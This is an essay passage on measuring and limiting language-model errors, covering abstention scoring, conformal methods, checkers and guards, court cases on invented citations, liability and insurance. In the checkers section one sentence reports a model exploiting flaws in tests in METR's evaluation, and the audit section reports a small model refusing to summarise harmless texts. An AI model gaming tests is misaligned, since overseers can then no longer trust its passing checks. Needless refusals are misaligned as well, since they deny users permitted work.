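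Premise 4 can hold even if the average error rate falls. A hospital deciding whether to let a model choose drugs needs the error rate for that task, even if the average over all the hospital's uses has fallen to 1.8%. In the fourth row of the table, the error rate on the longest tasks is still 10%. As long as people keep trying models on new work, some of that work will be near or beyond the limit of what the models do reliably, and users will need a way to find out which. This would stop mattering only if useful tasks ran out, or if firms limited models to tasks the models already did reliably.

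## Technical methods for separating reliable from unreliable uses

A hospital may want to use a model only for the drug doses it gets right. Engineers can make the model decline doubtful questions, give it sources, check its output with other software, or limit the tasks it receives. Each method works only under certain conditions and leaves some errors.

### Scoring that makes abstention worthwhile

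If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can only help. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the prompt. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

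p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A wrong answer costs 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The preprint prints 2 points for t = 0.75, a slip that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects. With a penalty of 2, answering would pay at any confidence above 67%.)

The penalty corresponds to the ratio of loss to gain in the break-even rule. In the earlier examples, a wrong support answer did 20 times as much harm as a right one did good, so the model should answer only above 95.2% confidence. For drug doses the ratio was 10,000, so the threshold is 99.99%. Kalai and colleagues accept that an ideal penalty would reflect the real harm, but benchmark designers can't know how much a mistake will harm each user. They prefer an explicit threshold, even an arbitrary one, because a single model can then do well at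 every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains. Testers can check whether it does so by comparing its right and wrong answers at several values of t.

The rule rewards abstaining on the right questions, but it gives the model no new information about which questions those are. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which trains and tests models with a rescaled version of the same rule, makes this limitation explicit. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time but assigns 99% confidence to every answer will answer everything at t = 0.9 and lose an average of 3 points per question.

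### Answering only above a threshold

An operator can also set a confidence threshold outside the model and send questions that fall below it to a person, as in the earlier example of routing support tickets. Researchers call this selective prediction. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow on when a classifier should reject an input.

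A stricter threshold lowers the error rate among the answers but also reduces the number of answers. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, measured this trade-off on 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. Here are their results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, converted to counts per 1,000 questions:

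| Rule | Answered | Right | Wrong | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 874 | 126 | 12.6% |
| One threshold for all questions | 849 | 790 | 59 | 7.0% |
| Stricter thresholds, set separately by difficulty | 478 | 469 | 9 | 1.8% |

The first threshold withholds 151 answers, of which 67 (44%) are wrong. The stricter thresholds withhold another 371, of which only 50 (13.5%) are wrong. Withholding is worthwhile when this percentage is above the break-even error rate. Only the first threshold is therefore worthwhile for draft emails, where the break-even rate is 16.7%, while the stricter ones are also worthwhile for support answers, where it is 4.8%. For drug doses, even the 1.8% error rate that remains is far too high.

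How much a threshold helps depends on the quality of the confidence score. With a 10% limit on errors, Qwen3-4B could answer 85% of the science questions, but Gemma-3-4B, a model of similar size, could answer only 29%. Gemma-3-4B was less accurate to begin with, and its scores were often low even when it was right.

A confidence score can also work for one kind of question and not for another. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had models verify their own answers. On science questions, one Qwen model could answer 46% of the questions at a 10% error rate using self-verification, but under 1% of them using the average probability of the answer's tokens. On questions about common misconceptions, self-verification cut the error rate among the most confident 80% of answers only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and a simpler score did better.

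### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods provide a statistical guarantee about the error rate, which a threshold picked by eye lacks. They choose the threshold using a calibration set, a collection of questions with known answers. In the version that Salem and colleagues use, the operator sets a maximum error rate, say 10%, and a confidence level, say 95%. For each possible threshold, the software counts the answers that would pass and the errors among them, then calculates the highest true error rate plausible given those counts. It picks the most permissive threshold for which that rate is within the operator's maximum.

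If 400 answers pass the threshold and 28 of them are wrong, the highest plausible error rate is about 9.5%, so the threshold is acceptable. If 32 are wrong, that rate rises to 10.6%, and the software has to try a stricter threshold. A calibration set of 25 questions is too small to support any threshold, because even if all 25 answers are right, the error rate could still be 11.3%.

Other conformal methods return a set of possible answers instead of abstaining. For example, a dose model might return "40 mg or 60 mg". Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, state the usual guarantee for a 90% target:

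P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 0.9

The guarantee holds for any model, although a bad model will need large prediction sets. The main assumption is that the calibration questions and the later ones are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source in random order. The guarantee also holds only on average, so a system can meet a 10% error limit overall while getting 30% of its answers for newborn babies wrong.

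Salem and colleagues found that, even without any change in the questions, Qwen3-4B's error rate under the single threshold exceeded the 10% budget in 11% of trials, when the guarantee allows 5%. They attribute this to the small calibration set of about 586 questions. The test sets were equally small, so chance probably added some failures in which the measured error rate exceeded the budget but the true rate did not.

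### When the questions or settings change

Salem and colleagues then deliberately broke the main assumption. They calibrated the threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, and tested it on a mixture in which half were hard. Qwen3-4B exceeded its budget in 47% of trials. This was partly because they had sorted the questions by the model's own confidence scores, but the figure was still 31% when they used another model's scores. Setting a separate threshold for each difficulty level reduced these figures to 0% and 2%.

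Separate thresholds work well if the operator has anticipated the groups and has enough calibration questions for each, but they don't help with kinds of questions that nobody foresaw. Experienced users seem to bring harder work to a model that has worked well for them, and its error rate can then rise above the allowed level even if the model and threshold stay the same.

Small changes to the system can do as much damage. When Salem and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to reason before answering but kept the old threshold, 20.3% of its answers were wrong. A new threshold brought this down to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions instead of 67%. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) found that in eight small models, changing the temperature or lowering the numerical precision to save memory can also invalidate the calibration,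 even when the questions stay the same.

Lin and colleagues calibrated 16 older open models on one academic subject and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. For every model, some pairs fell well below the 90% target, and for several models more than half the pairs missed it. Giving more weight to calibration questions that resembled the new ones helped, but it made the sets of answers somewhat larger. This weighting requires a batch of the new questions in advance, though not their answers.

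Rudner and Toner (2024) write in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that it is often impossible to detect that the assumption has failed, and that it fails in just those situations where models are prone to error and people most want a warning. This is a little too pessimistic for uses where someone can establish the right answer afterwards. For example, a hospital could have a pharmacist check 300 randomly chosen accepted doses each month. If all 300 were right, the rule of three would put that month's error rate below about 1%. But this check would be far too weak for a use that needs an error rate below 1 in 10,000, and it would find a problem only after patients had received the doses.

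### When stated confidence is useless

A confidence threshold cannot separate right answers from wrong ones when a model is about as confident in both. The August 2026 audit *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* found this problem in the version of Apple's on-device language model that outside developers can build into their apps. The model's stated confidence in its factual answers averaged 98.8%. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence about 47% of the time, which is no better than chance. More than two-thirds of its factual answers were both wrong and given with a stated confidence of at least 80%.

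The model confidently answered 69% of 110 questions that contained a false premise, such as questions about something that doesn't exist. It also refused to summarise 18% of 310 harmless texts, while three other small models refused none of them. A classifier that used 15 features visible to a user, including length and hedging, barely distinguished confident right answers from confident wrong ones.

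Asking each question five times and abstaining when the answers disagreed worked much better. On a set of 103 factual questions, the reported percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 44 | 59 | 0 |
| Five answers, with abstention when they disagree | 24 | 5 | 74 |

With repeated attempts, the number of confidently invented answers to 76 questions with false premises dropped from 57 to 2. Repetition probably helps because an invented answer tends to change between attempts, while a fact the model has learned stays the same. Like voting, it misses mistakes that the model makes every time.

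The gain required repeating the questions, which used five times as much computation, and withholding 20 right answers along with 54 wrong ones. The system left 72% of the questions unanswered, and 17% of the answers it did give were wrong. With only 29 answers, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 36%. The audit covers one very small model at one setting, so its figures are no guide to large models, but it does show that developers should test a confidence signal before basing a threshold on it.

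### Supplying sources

Retrieval can supply facts that a model never learned, but even with the right document in the prompt, the model may add claims that the document doesn't contain.

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search legal databases before answering. The tools did better than GPT-4 on its own, but between 17% and 33% of their answers still misstated the law or cited a source that did not support the claim. These percentages are historical, since the products and the models inside them are now old.

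Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, studied a narrower question with newer models, giving each model sufficient reference material for the answer so that it didn't have to search. The material consistently improved the answers, most of all for facts that a model might not have memorised. When Qwen3-4B had the Wikipedia pages of little-known people, it wrote biographies about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, both far larger models. But a legal tool has to find the right case first, so these results can't show how much the tools the Stanford team tested have improved.

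Chen and colleagues also tried to guarantee accuracy by splitting each answer into separate claims, scoring each claim, and removing those below a conformal threshold. If the calibration questions match the later ones, all the remaining claims are true with a chosen probability, such as 90%. However, an answer with no claims left counts as true, and at strict settings many answers ended up empty or useless. The guarantee also failed when the questions changed or when the researchers added distracting material.

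This kind of filter can't add a fact that the model left out, and it can do harm by removing one. Suppose an answer contains the claims "the usual dose is 40 mg" and "halve the dose for patients with kidney disease". If the filter removes the second claim, the remaining claim is true, but a patient with kidney disease who follows it gets twice the right dose.

Small models trained only to judge whether a passage supports a claim did so as well as general language models or better, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

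### Checkers that reject wrong answers

For some tasks, ordinary software can check whether an output is acceptable. A proof assistant accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from stated rules. A type system rejects programs that combine data in forbidden ways, such as adding milligrams to micrograms. Tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

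If a checker accepts every right output and rejects every wrong one, users never receive a wrong result, and the model's errors only lead to retries. A model that is right on one attempt in five needs five attempts on average. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a more efficient loop. When a verifier rejects a program, it can sometimes produce a counterexample, an input on which the program fails, and the software returns this to the model for the next attempt.

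Some tools prevent certain errors instead of catching them. As Arbuzov and colleagues note in *The Architecture of Errors*, constrained decoding assigns zero probability to every token that would break a required format. The model then can't put a word where a number belongs, but it can still write 400 mg instead of 40 mg, since both have the right format.

An output that passes a checker can still be wrong if the checker omits a requirement. Suppose the specification for a list-sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that specification, and a proof assistant will correctly confirm this. Tests have the further weakness of covering only the inputs that somebody chose.

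Retries make an incomplete test more dangerous when the model is weak. Suppose the tests pass every right program and also 2% of wrong ones, and the model keeps trying until a program passes:

| Attempts that are right | Average attempts until one passes | Accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.2% |
| 20% | 4.6 | 7.4% |
| 1% | 34 | 66% |

The tests are the same in each row, but when the model can hardly do the task, most of the programs that pass are wrong. A team that trusts its tests because they worked well on easy tasks may therefore accept many wrong programs on harder ones. A model that exploits flaws in tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation, would raise the 2% itself. An operator can limit the danger by capping the number of attempts and calling in a person after a long run of failures.

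### Restricting the domain

A general assistant can receive any question, whereas a firm can fix the kind of question, the tools, the documents and the acceptance standard. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that fixing these changes the reliability problem. Their definition of a fixed domain also holds constant the data formats, the class of users, the safety rules, the length of the work and the period of time, so reviewing contracts from one country is a different domain from reviewing contracts from several.

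They begin with a negative result for domains without such limits. If new kinds of failure keep appearing that no finite set of earlier remedies covers, no finite set of remedies can keep the error rate low for every kind. This result follows almost immediately from its assumption, so it gives little reason to believe the assumption. They also point out that the uncovered failures could be so rare that users hardly ever encounter them.

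Arbuzov and colleagues claim that failures within a fixed domain belong to a small number of recurring kinds. They cite a study of 83 models on 35 datasets that sorted failures into 17 categories, with most failures in a few of them. In another study, of short programming problems, two error types accounted for 86% of failures. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of the two is Python's assertion error, which in these tests means that a program ran and gave a wrong result. Programs can give wrong results for many unrelated reasons that no single remedy will fix.

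To predict how large the catalogue of failures will become, the paper assumes that the number of kinds discovered after T failures is at most

A + σ ln T

where A and σ depend on the domain. Setting A to zero and using the totals from three published catalogues gives values of σ between 0.87 and 1.85. The upper value comes from 17 categories in roughly 10,000 failures, since 17/ln 10,000 is 1.85. If the formula holds with equality at that value, finding five more kinds of failure takes about 15 times as many observed failures, and finding ten more takes about 220 times as many.

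Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that these totals are not discovery curves, which plot how the number of distinct kinds of error grows as researchers sample more failures. Nobody has published such a curve for any catalogue of language-model errors. One total per catalogue can't show whether growth is logarithmic or faster, and the total also depends on how finely the researchers divided the failures. A firm could test the claim by sampling 100, 1,000 and 10,000 failures from one deployment and checking whether new kinds of error become rare. They also note that their ideas are untested on agents' work and on very long tasks.

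The catalogue of failures may be hardest to complete where it matters most. If a hospital sets 200 doses a day with a model that is wrong once in 1,000, it sees one failure every five days on average. Collecting 1,000 failures would take nearly 14 years, and the model, the drugs and the patients would all have changed by then.

The paper's formula also suggests that a partial catalogue is not enough for strict uses. It assumes that the m most common of N kinds of failure account for a share ln m / ln N of all failures. If there are 17 kinds and each remedy works perfectly, remedies for the five most common kinds remove 57% of failures, which more than halves the error rate. Removing 90% takes 13 remedies, and removing 99%, a hundredfold reduction, takes all 17.

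Real remedies may do better because one tool can fix several kinds of failure. For example, letting a model run Python removes arithmetic errors in sums, unit conversions and dates. In an older experiment that the paper cites, access to Python raised the success rate on hard word problems from 20.1% to 61.5%, and most of the remaining failures occurred because the model misunderstood the problem.

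### Guarding a complex system with a simpler one

In a restricted domain, engineers may also be able to build a simple guard, even if they can't analyse the model. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of automatic emergency braking. A self-driving car's main system uses machine learning to recognise roads, vehicles and pedestrians, and they hold that nobody can give strong assurance that it will do so correctly. An emergency brake needs little more than a radar and the laws of motion, and engineers can analyse it thoroughly within a very narrow domain, such as collisions ahead on a highway at less than 80 miles an hour.

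The guard gives strong assurance against one hazard, provided the car stays in that domain and the sensor works, but it does nothing about other hazards. It can also brake when there is no danger, or brake hard enough to cause a rear-end collision. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest adding a second learned system between the main system and the guard. For example, the main system might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The intermediate system would treat the object simply as a possible obstacle and change lanes early, so the guard would not need to brake. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it is hard to show how much protection this kind of diversity adds in a particular case.

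A hospital could check its model's doses against a table of the lowest and highest safe dose of each drug at each body weight. The check would stop 400 mg where the limit is 60 mg, but it would pass 60 mg where 40 mg is right. Suppose the model is wrong once in 1,000 doses, and the check stops 95% of the wrong doses and, by mistake, one right dose in 200. The error rate drops to 1 in 20,000. At 200 doses a day, the check raises about one false alarm a day and catches a real mistake about every five days. Staff who see five false alarms for each real one may start to override the check without looking, and the hospital then loses most of the benefit.

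Bloomfield and Rushby are much less hopeful about general-purpose language models, because nobody can list the hazards without knowing how people will use the model. They also hold that language models have no model of the world and are therefore "completely unpredictable". That is an overstatement, given how consistently the best models now answer the same elementary question. Bloomfield and Rushby's case for guards doesn't depend on it, because a guard is useful whenever its designers understand the guard and the hazard better than they understand the system it protects.

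### Choosing the threshold and keeping users inside it

Software can enforce a threshold, but the organisation that deploys the model has to choose it, because the right value depends on the gains and losses in the break-even rule. A developer that sells the same model to a phone shop and a pharmacy doesn't know those figures for either customer. The developer can help by reporting error rates at several thresholds and by giving notice before it changes the model.

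Software design can help keep users inside the tested domain. A form that accepts only a drug, a weight and a diagnosis keeps out most unsuitable questions, and an agent without permission to issue refunds can't issue a wrong one. With a free-text box, the software has to classify each question as inside or outside the domain, and that classification has its own error rate. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a selector that switches between guards for different driving conditions, which raises the same difficulty. They think the selector would probably need machine learning too, but that its task is simple enough to make adequate assurance possible.

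Rudner and Toner say that a system's users need to understand its uncertainty estimates and know when those estimates may be wrong. Users also need time to act on the estimates. The stricter thresholds for Qwen3-4B would send 522 of every 1,000 questions to a person. If an organisation has enough staff to review only 150, the queue will grow and managers will be tempted to relax the threshold, even though a wrong answer would do as much harm as before. A hospital could allow only its chief pharmacist to change the threshold and require recalibration whenever the model, the prompt or the mix of patients changes.

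## Professional norms, liability and law as limits on use

A hospital that lets only its chief pharmacist change a confidence threshold has added a social rule to a technical one. Social rules can limit how people use models even when nobody knows a model's error rate or agrees on an acceptable one. They can specify who must check an output, who is responsible for a mistake, or which jobs a model must not do. Courts have applied such rules to language models since 2023.

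### The duty to check court filings

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and a language model can invent a decision complete with judge, date and quotations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, lawyers suing an airline cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the judge asked about them, the lawyers stood by the cases and supplied copies, which ChatGPT had also written. According to the legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge named on a fake opinion. Charlotin notes that the judge punished them more for defending the fake cases than for first citing them.

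American professional bodies and courts have spelled out what lawyers must do when they use AI. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, analyses the rules that apply in New York. In Formal Opinion 512, the American Bar Association tells lawyers to understand a tool's limits and to check its output in proportion to the tool and the task. They may check less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the results. Since June 2026, New York judges have been able to adopt a stricter model rule. It requires anyone who files a document written with AI to make sure that it contains no invented cases or statutes, and their signature certifies that they did.

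New York's policy for judges and court staff also treats general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal research and writing, but regards translation and transcription as less sensitive. None of these rules includes a tolerable error rate.

Williams objects that the rules still depend on error rates. A lawyer can't check "in proportion" to a tool's weaknesses without knowing what they are, and nobody has measured how often legal tools fail at particular tasks, how badly they fail, or how often reviewers notice. In his view, the courts have substituted training, checklists and signatures for that evidence. This is a fair criticism of the duty to understand the tool, but it applies less to the duty to confirm that a cited case exists, which a lawyer can do without statistics.

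Responsibility can also be hard to assign because several people may handle one filing. In a Delaware case described in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a judge found three lawyers at fault for invented authorities but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for it. Opponents may also share responsibility, since the court in *Elizondo v. City of Laredo* said it expected all parties to point out false citations, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*.

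Some sanctions have been harsher than the fine in *Mata*. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge removed a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of his opponents' costs.

A firm's policies don't guarantee that its lawyers check their filings. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee at a firm that had trained more than 200 employees. After learning that quotations in his filing were false, he filed a correction that deleted the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court fined him $2,500 personally but did not fine the firm.

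### What the count of cases shows

Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). In June it held about 1,600 cases from 35 countries, including 1,116 from the United States, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Although the total has grown, the number of new cases has been falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had produced 117 by November 23, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter, though he may still find more decisions from those weeks.

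The number of recorded cases depends on several things besides how carefully lawyers check:

recorded cases = filings × share written with AI × share of those with invented material left in × share that a court notices and Charlotin finds

The second factor has grown a great deal. In a sample of 1,600 federal complaints cited by Williams, the share that software flagged as AI-written rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. The database could therefore have grown early on even if lawyers were checking more carefully each year. For the same reason, cases per AI-assisted filing have probably fallen more than recorded cases have recently. If AI use grew by a third between the first and third quarters of 2026, a 19% drop in recorded cases would mean 39% fewer cases per AI-assisted filing.

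Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline, but *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found no consistent fall in the rate of invented legal citations across eight generations of ChatGPT. Lawyers may have moved to tools that look cases up, or may be checking more, and the database can't separate these explanations.

The errors may also be shifting toward kinds that courts notice less often. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court as saying in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements. A clerk can discover in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to find that it doesn't support the argument.

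Charlotin concludes that invented citations are not a major problem. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* puts the American rate at one documented case per 41,000 cases filed since the start of 2023. Clio, which sells software to lawyers, concedes that its figure counts only the errors that somebody caught. The denominator also includes millions of cases in which nobody used AI, so the figure is a poor measure of the risk of using a model for a brief.

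In Britain the problem of AI-invented citations doesn't appear to be fading. The barrister Matthew Lee knew of two or three cases in February 2025 and expected better technology to solve it. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that his collection had reached 100 entries by October 2026, including suspected and disputed ones. A separate search of judgments from England and Wales found at least 25 affected cases in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI had invented. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior prosecutor who cited an imaginary case to the High Court, apparently after an AI answer appeared in an internet search.

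Professional discipline reaches only some of the people who file such documents. Lee categorises 64% of his entries under people who represent themselves and 18% under lawyers. People without lawyers have no licence to lose and often lack access to a legal database. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 descriptions on Reddit of people using AI for legal advice. Only a minority mentioned checking the advice, for instance by asking a second model, though the others may have checked without saying so. Williams reports that low-income Americans get too little help, or none, with 92% of their civil legal problems, so for many of them the alternative to an unreliable model is no advice.

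### Whether checking cancels the time saved

If lawyers must check everything a model writes, they may save no time by using it. Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, calls this the verification-value paradox. His paper *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) argues that any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to check by hand, so the net value of AI to lawyers is often negligible. Xira quotes his definition of net value as the efficiency gain minus the cost of checking. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj presents the paradox as a hypothesis, reasoning that the more lawyers trust a model, the more its mistakes harm clients and the more important checking becomes.

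*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, replies that checking is already part of a lawyer's job, as lawyers check memos from junior colleagues and reports from experts. It also objects that Yuvaraj has no data on how long it takes to check AI's work compared with anyone else's.

Suppose a model saves a lawyer five hours of drafting on a brief with 20 citations. Looking up each case to confirm that it exists takes two minutes, or 40 minutes in all. Reading each one to confirm that it supports the argument takes another 15 minutes, or five hours in all. She would have had to read the cases even if she had found them herself, so using the model adds only the 40 minutes, and she still saves over four hours. A lawyer who used to copy citations without reading them would save nothing, because she would now be doing the reading that was already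 her duty.

A lawyer who replied to the critique in its comments pointed out two problems that this calculation leaves out. Establishing that an invented case doesn't exist can take a long time, because the searcher never knows when to stop looking. The model may also have omitted an important case. Williams argues that reviewing the output can't reveal an omission, so the only way to find one is to redo the research. If the model saved six hours of searching and the lawyer needs six hours to be sure that it missed nothing, the paradox holds and no time has been saved overall.

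The paradox is therefore strongest for tasks whose output must be complete, and weak where a wrong answer is easy to recognise. A lawyer who asks a model to shorten a letter she wrote herself can quickly see whether it changed her meaning, and a programmer with thorough tests can check code in seconds. A more capable model doesn't make either check slower, so there is no general reason for checking time to rise in step with the time saved.

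Software can make some legal checks cheaper, but it isn't yet good enough to replace a reader. *Who Checks the Citations?* planted false citations in 1,300 excerpts from briefs and asked AI agents to find them. The best agent achieved an F1 score of 68.8%, which combines precision (the share of flagged citations that were false) and recall (the share of false citations that were flagged). If the two were equal, the agent would miss about 31 of every 100 false citations. All the systems had the most trouble with citations that misrepresented what a real case had decided.

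A lawyer who skips the check also burdens other people. Judge Linda Kevins of New York, quoted in the June report on court filings, complained that such blunders waste the court's and the other side's time and money. Yuvaraj's calculation of value to lawyers leaves out this waste, which could exceed what a tool saves.

### Rules about understanding

Academic publishers also face invented references. Yian Yin's *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references in 2025 papers were invented. It also found that preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

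Some conferences hold referees responsible for AI errors in their reports. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, may discipline a referee for any AI-generated falsehood in a report, including by rejecting all the referee's own papers. The *Policy for AI in Reviewing* of QIP, a quantum information conference, makes referees responsible for every claim in their reports and requires them to verify any AI analysis they rely on.

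For 2027, STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, requires each submission to include a video in which an author explains the paper. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives the reason that AI tools now let people make progress on important open problems without understanding them. Under the *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes, with the author visible and speaking in person. Reviewers need not watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Authors and reviewers may use AI, and authors must disclose any substantial use. The *Call for Papers* also requires every listed author to be human and makes the authors fully responsible for the contents.

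A rule that authors must understand their work catches different failures from a rule that the work must be accurate. Suppose an AI writes a correct proof and a computer verifies every step, but the person who submits it can't say why the problem matters. The paper passes any test of accuracy but fails STOC's test of understanding. Another author may give an excellent video talk about a proof with a subtle mistake in it, so reviewers still have to check the proof.

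If models stopped making mistakes, a duty to check model-written proofs would become pointless, but a conference would still want speakers who can answer questions. A rule about understanding would therefore limit the use of models even if premise 1, the claim that models always keep some error rate, were false.

STOC's committee describes the rules as experiments. There are no results yet because authors will not learn the committee's decisions until February 2027. The committee also limited each author to five papers, partly to control the number of submissions. It expected between 1,200 and 1,600 submissions, but the STOC website lists 1,665, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. The number might have been higher without the limit.

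Courts may come to want something similar. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026), a growing number of filings cite real cases in confident language but show no sign that a lawyer has engaged with the evidence. These filings would all pass a citation check. A judge could instead question the lawyer about the argument at a hearing, which would serve the same purpose as STOC's video.

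### Who answers for a false statement

Liability law lets a company choose its own safeguards but holds it responsible for the errors that remain. On June 9, 2026, a Munich court held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that the summaries had associated two local publishers with scams and subscription traps, apparently by confusing them with other companies. None of the web pages that Google linked to made that association, so the court treated the claims as Google's own statements.

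Google argued that users could check the sources, but the court refused to put that burden on them. The company told reporters that the overwhelming majority of its summaries are accurate, and TechCentral's *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (2026) reports that it plans to challenge the judgment and considers the errors isolated. Both claims about accuracy could be true without helping the two publishers, because under the court's approach a low average error rate doesn't excuse a particular false accusation.

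The order is a temporary injunction that forbids Google from repeating the claims. Complying is much easier than preventing every error, because Google could filter out any summary that mentions the two publishers alongside fraud and leave the rest of the system unchanged. A rule that made Google pay for every false accusation would give it a reason to reduce the total number.

In May 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The judge relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings to users about errors, and the journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words.

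Air Canada's passenger bought a ticket because of what the chatbot told him, while nobody acted on the story about Walters. The cases also differ in what a user could reasonably do to check the statement, since a passenger who has already asked the airline has no better source.

Schneier and Sanders support the Munich approach. According to Heaton's summary in *You can't blame the AI* (2026), they argue that a company would be liable for errors by human writers it had hired, so it shouldn't escape liability by using a machine. They accept that this could make many current uses of AI agents unprofitable, including AI lawyers and doctors. Losing those services would hurt people who have no other lawyer or doctor. But if an AI lawyer is profitable only because its clients bear the losses from its mistakes, its profits don't show that it does more good than harm.

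A company can't easily claim that it didn't foresee its model's errors. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that false statements by AI are a foreseeable engineering risk, not a random glitch. On that view, evidence of residual error strengthens the case for liability, because a firm that deploys a model knows that some of the model's answers will be wrong.

### Accuracy duties and insurance

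Regulators can also require safeguards before anyone suffers harm. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers' credit, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout their use. The article sets no minimum figure, but developers must state the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions they give customers. A buyer could then compare the stated rate with the break-even rate for the job.

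The Act, passed in 2024, set August 2026 as the starting date for most of these duties and August 2027 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, because the technical standards that explain how to comply weren't ready.

Declared accuracy is useful only if the developer's test resembles the customer's work. Most uses of language models also fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. Article 15 does not apply to a shop's customer-service chatbot, for example, so ordinary liability matters more there.

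Insurers could price the liability risk of unreliable models by charging less to firms with good safeguards, which would reward those firms before any accident happened. Some insurers have chosen to avoid the risk instead. In January 2026 Verisk, a data company whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Businesses with such a clause have to pay for the errors themselves. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) lists insurers, along with courts and regulators, among those leaving businesses to pay.

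An insurance exclusion gives a firm a strong reason to be careful, provided the firm can afford the loss. A start-up with $50,000 in the bank has little reason to prevent a $5 million claim it could never pay, and the victim would go without compensation. Compulsory insurance would protect victims better, but insurers need to know how often a tool fails to set a premium, and they lack the same evidence that Williams found lacking in the courts.

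### Why people check less as errors become rarer

All these rules rely on somebody noticing mistakes, and people notice a smaller share of them when mistakes are rare. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Even highly motivated people can't watch closely for rare events for more than about half an hour. Operators also lose skill from lack of practice, although the remaining failures are the unusual ones that demand the most skill.

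After reviewing 50 AI drafts with no false citations, a lawyer has less reason to look closely at the next one. If she no longer does her own research, she is also less likely to notice that a case is missing.

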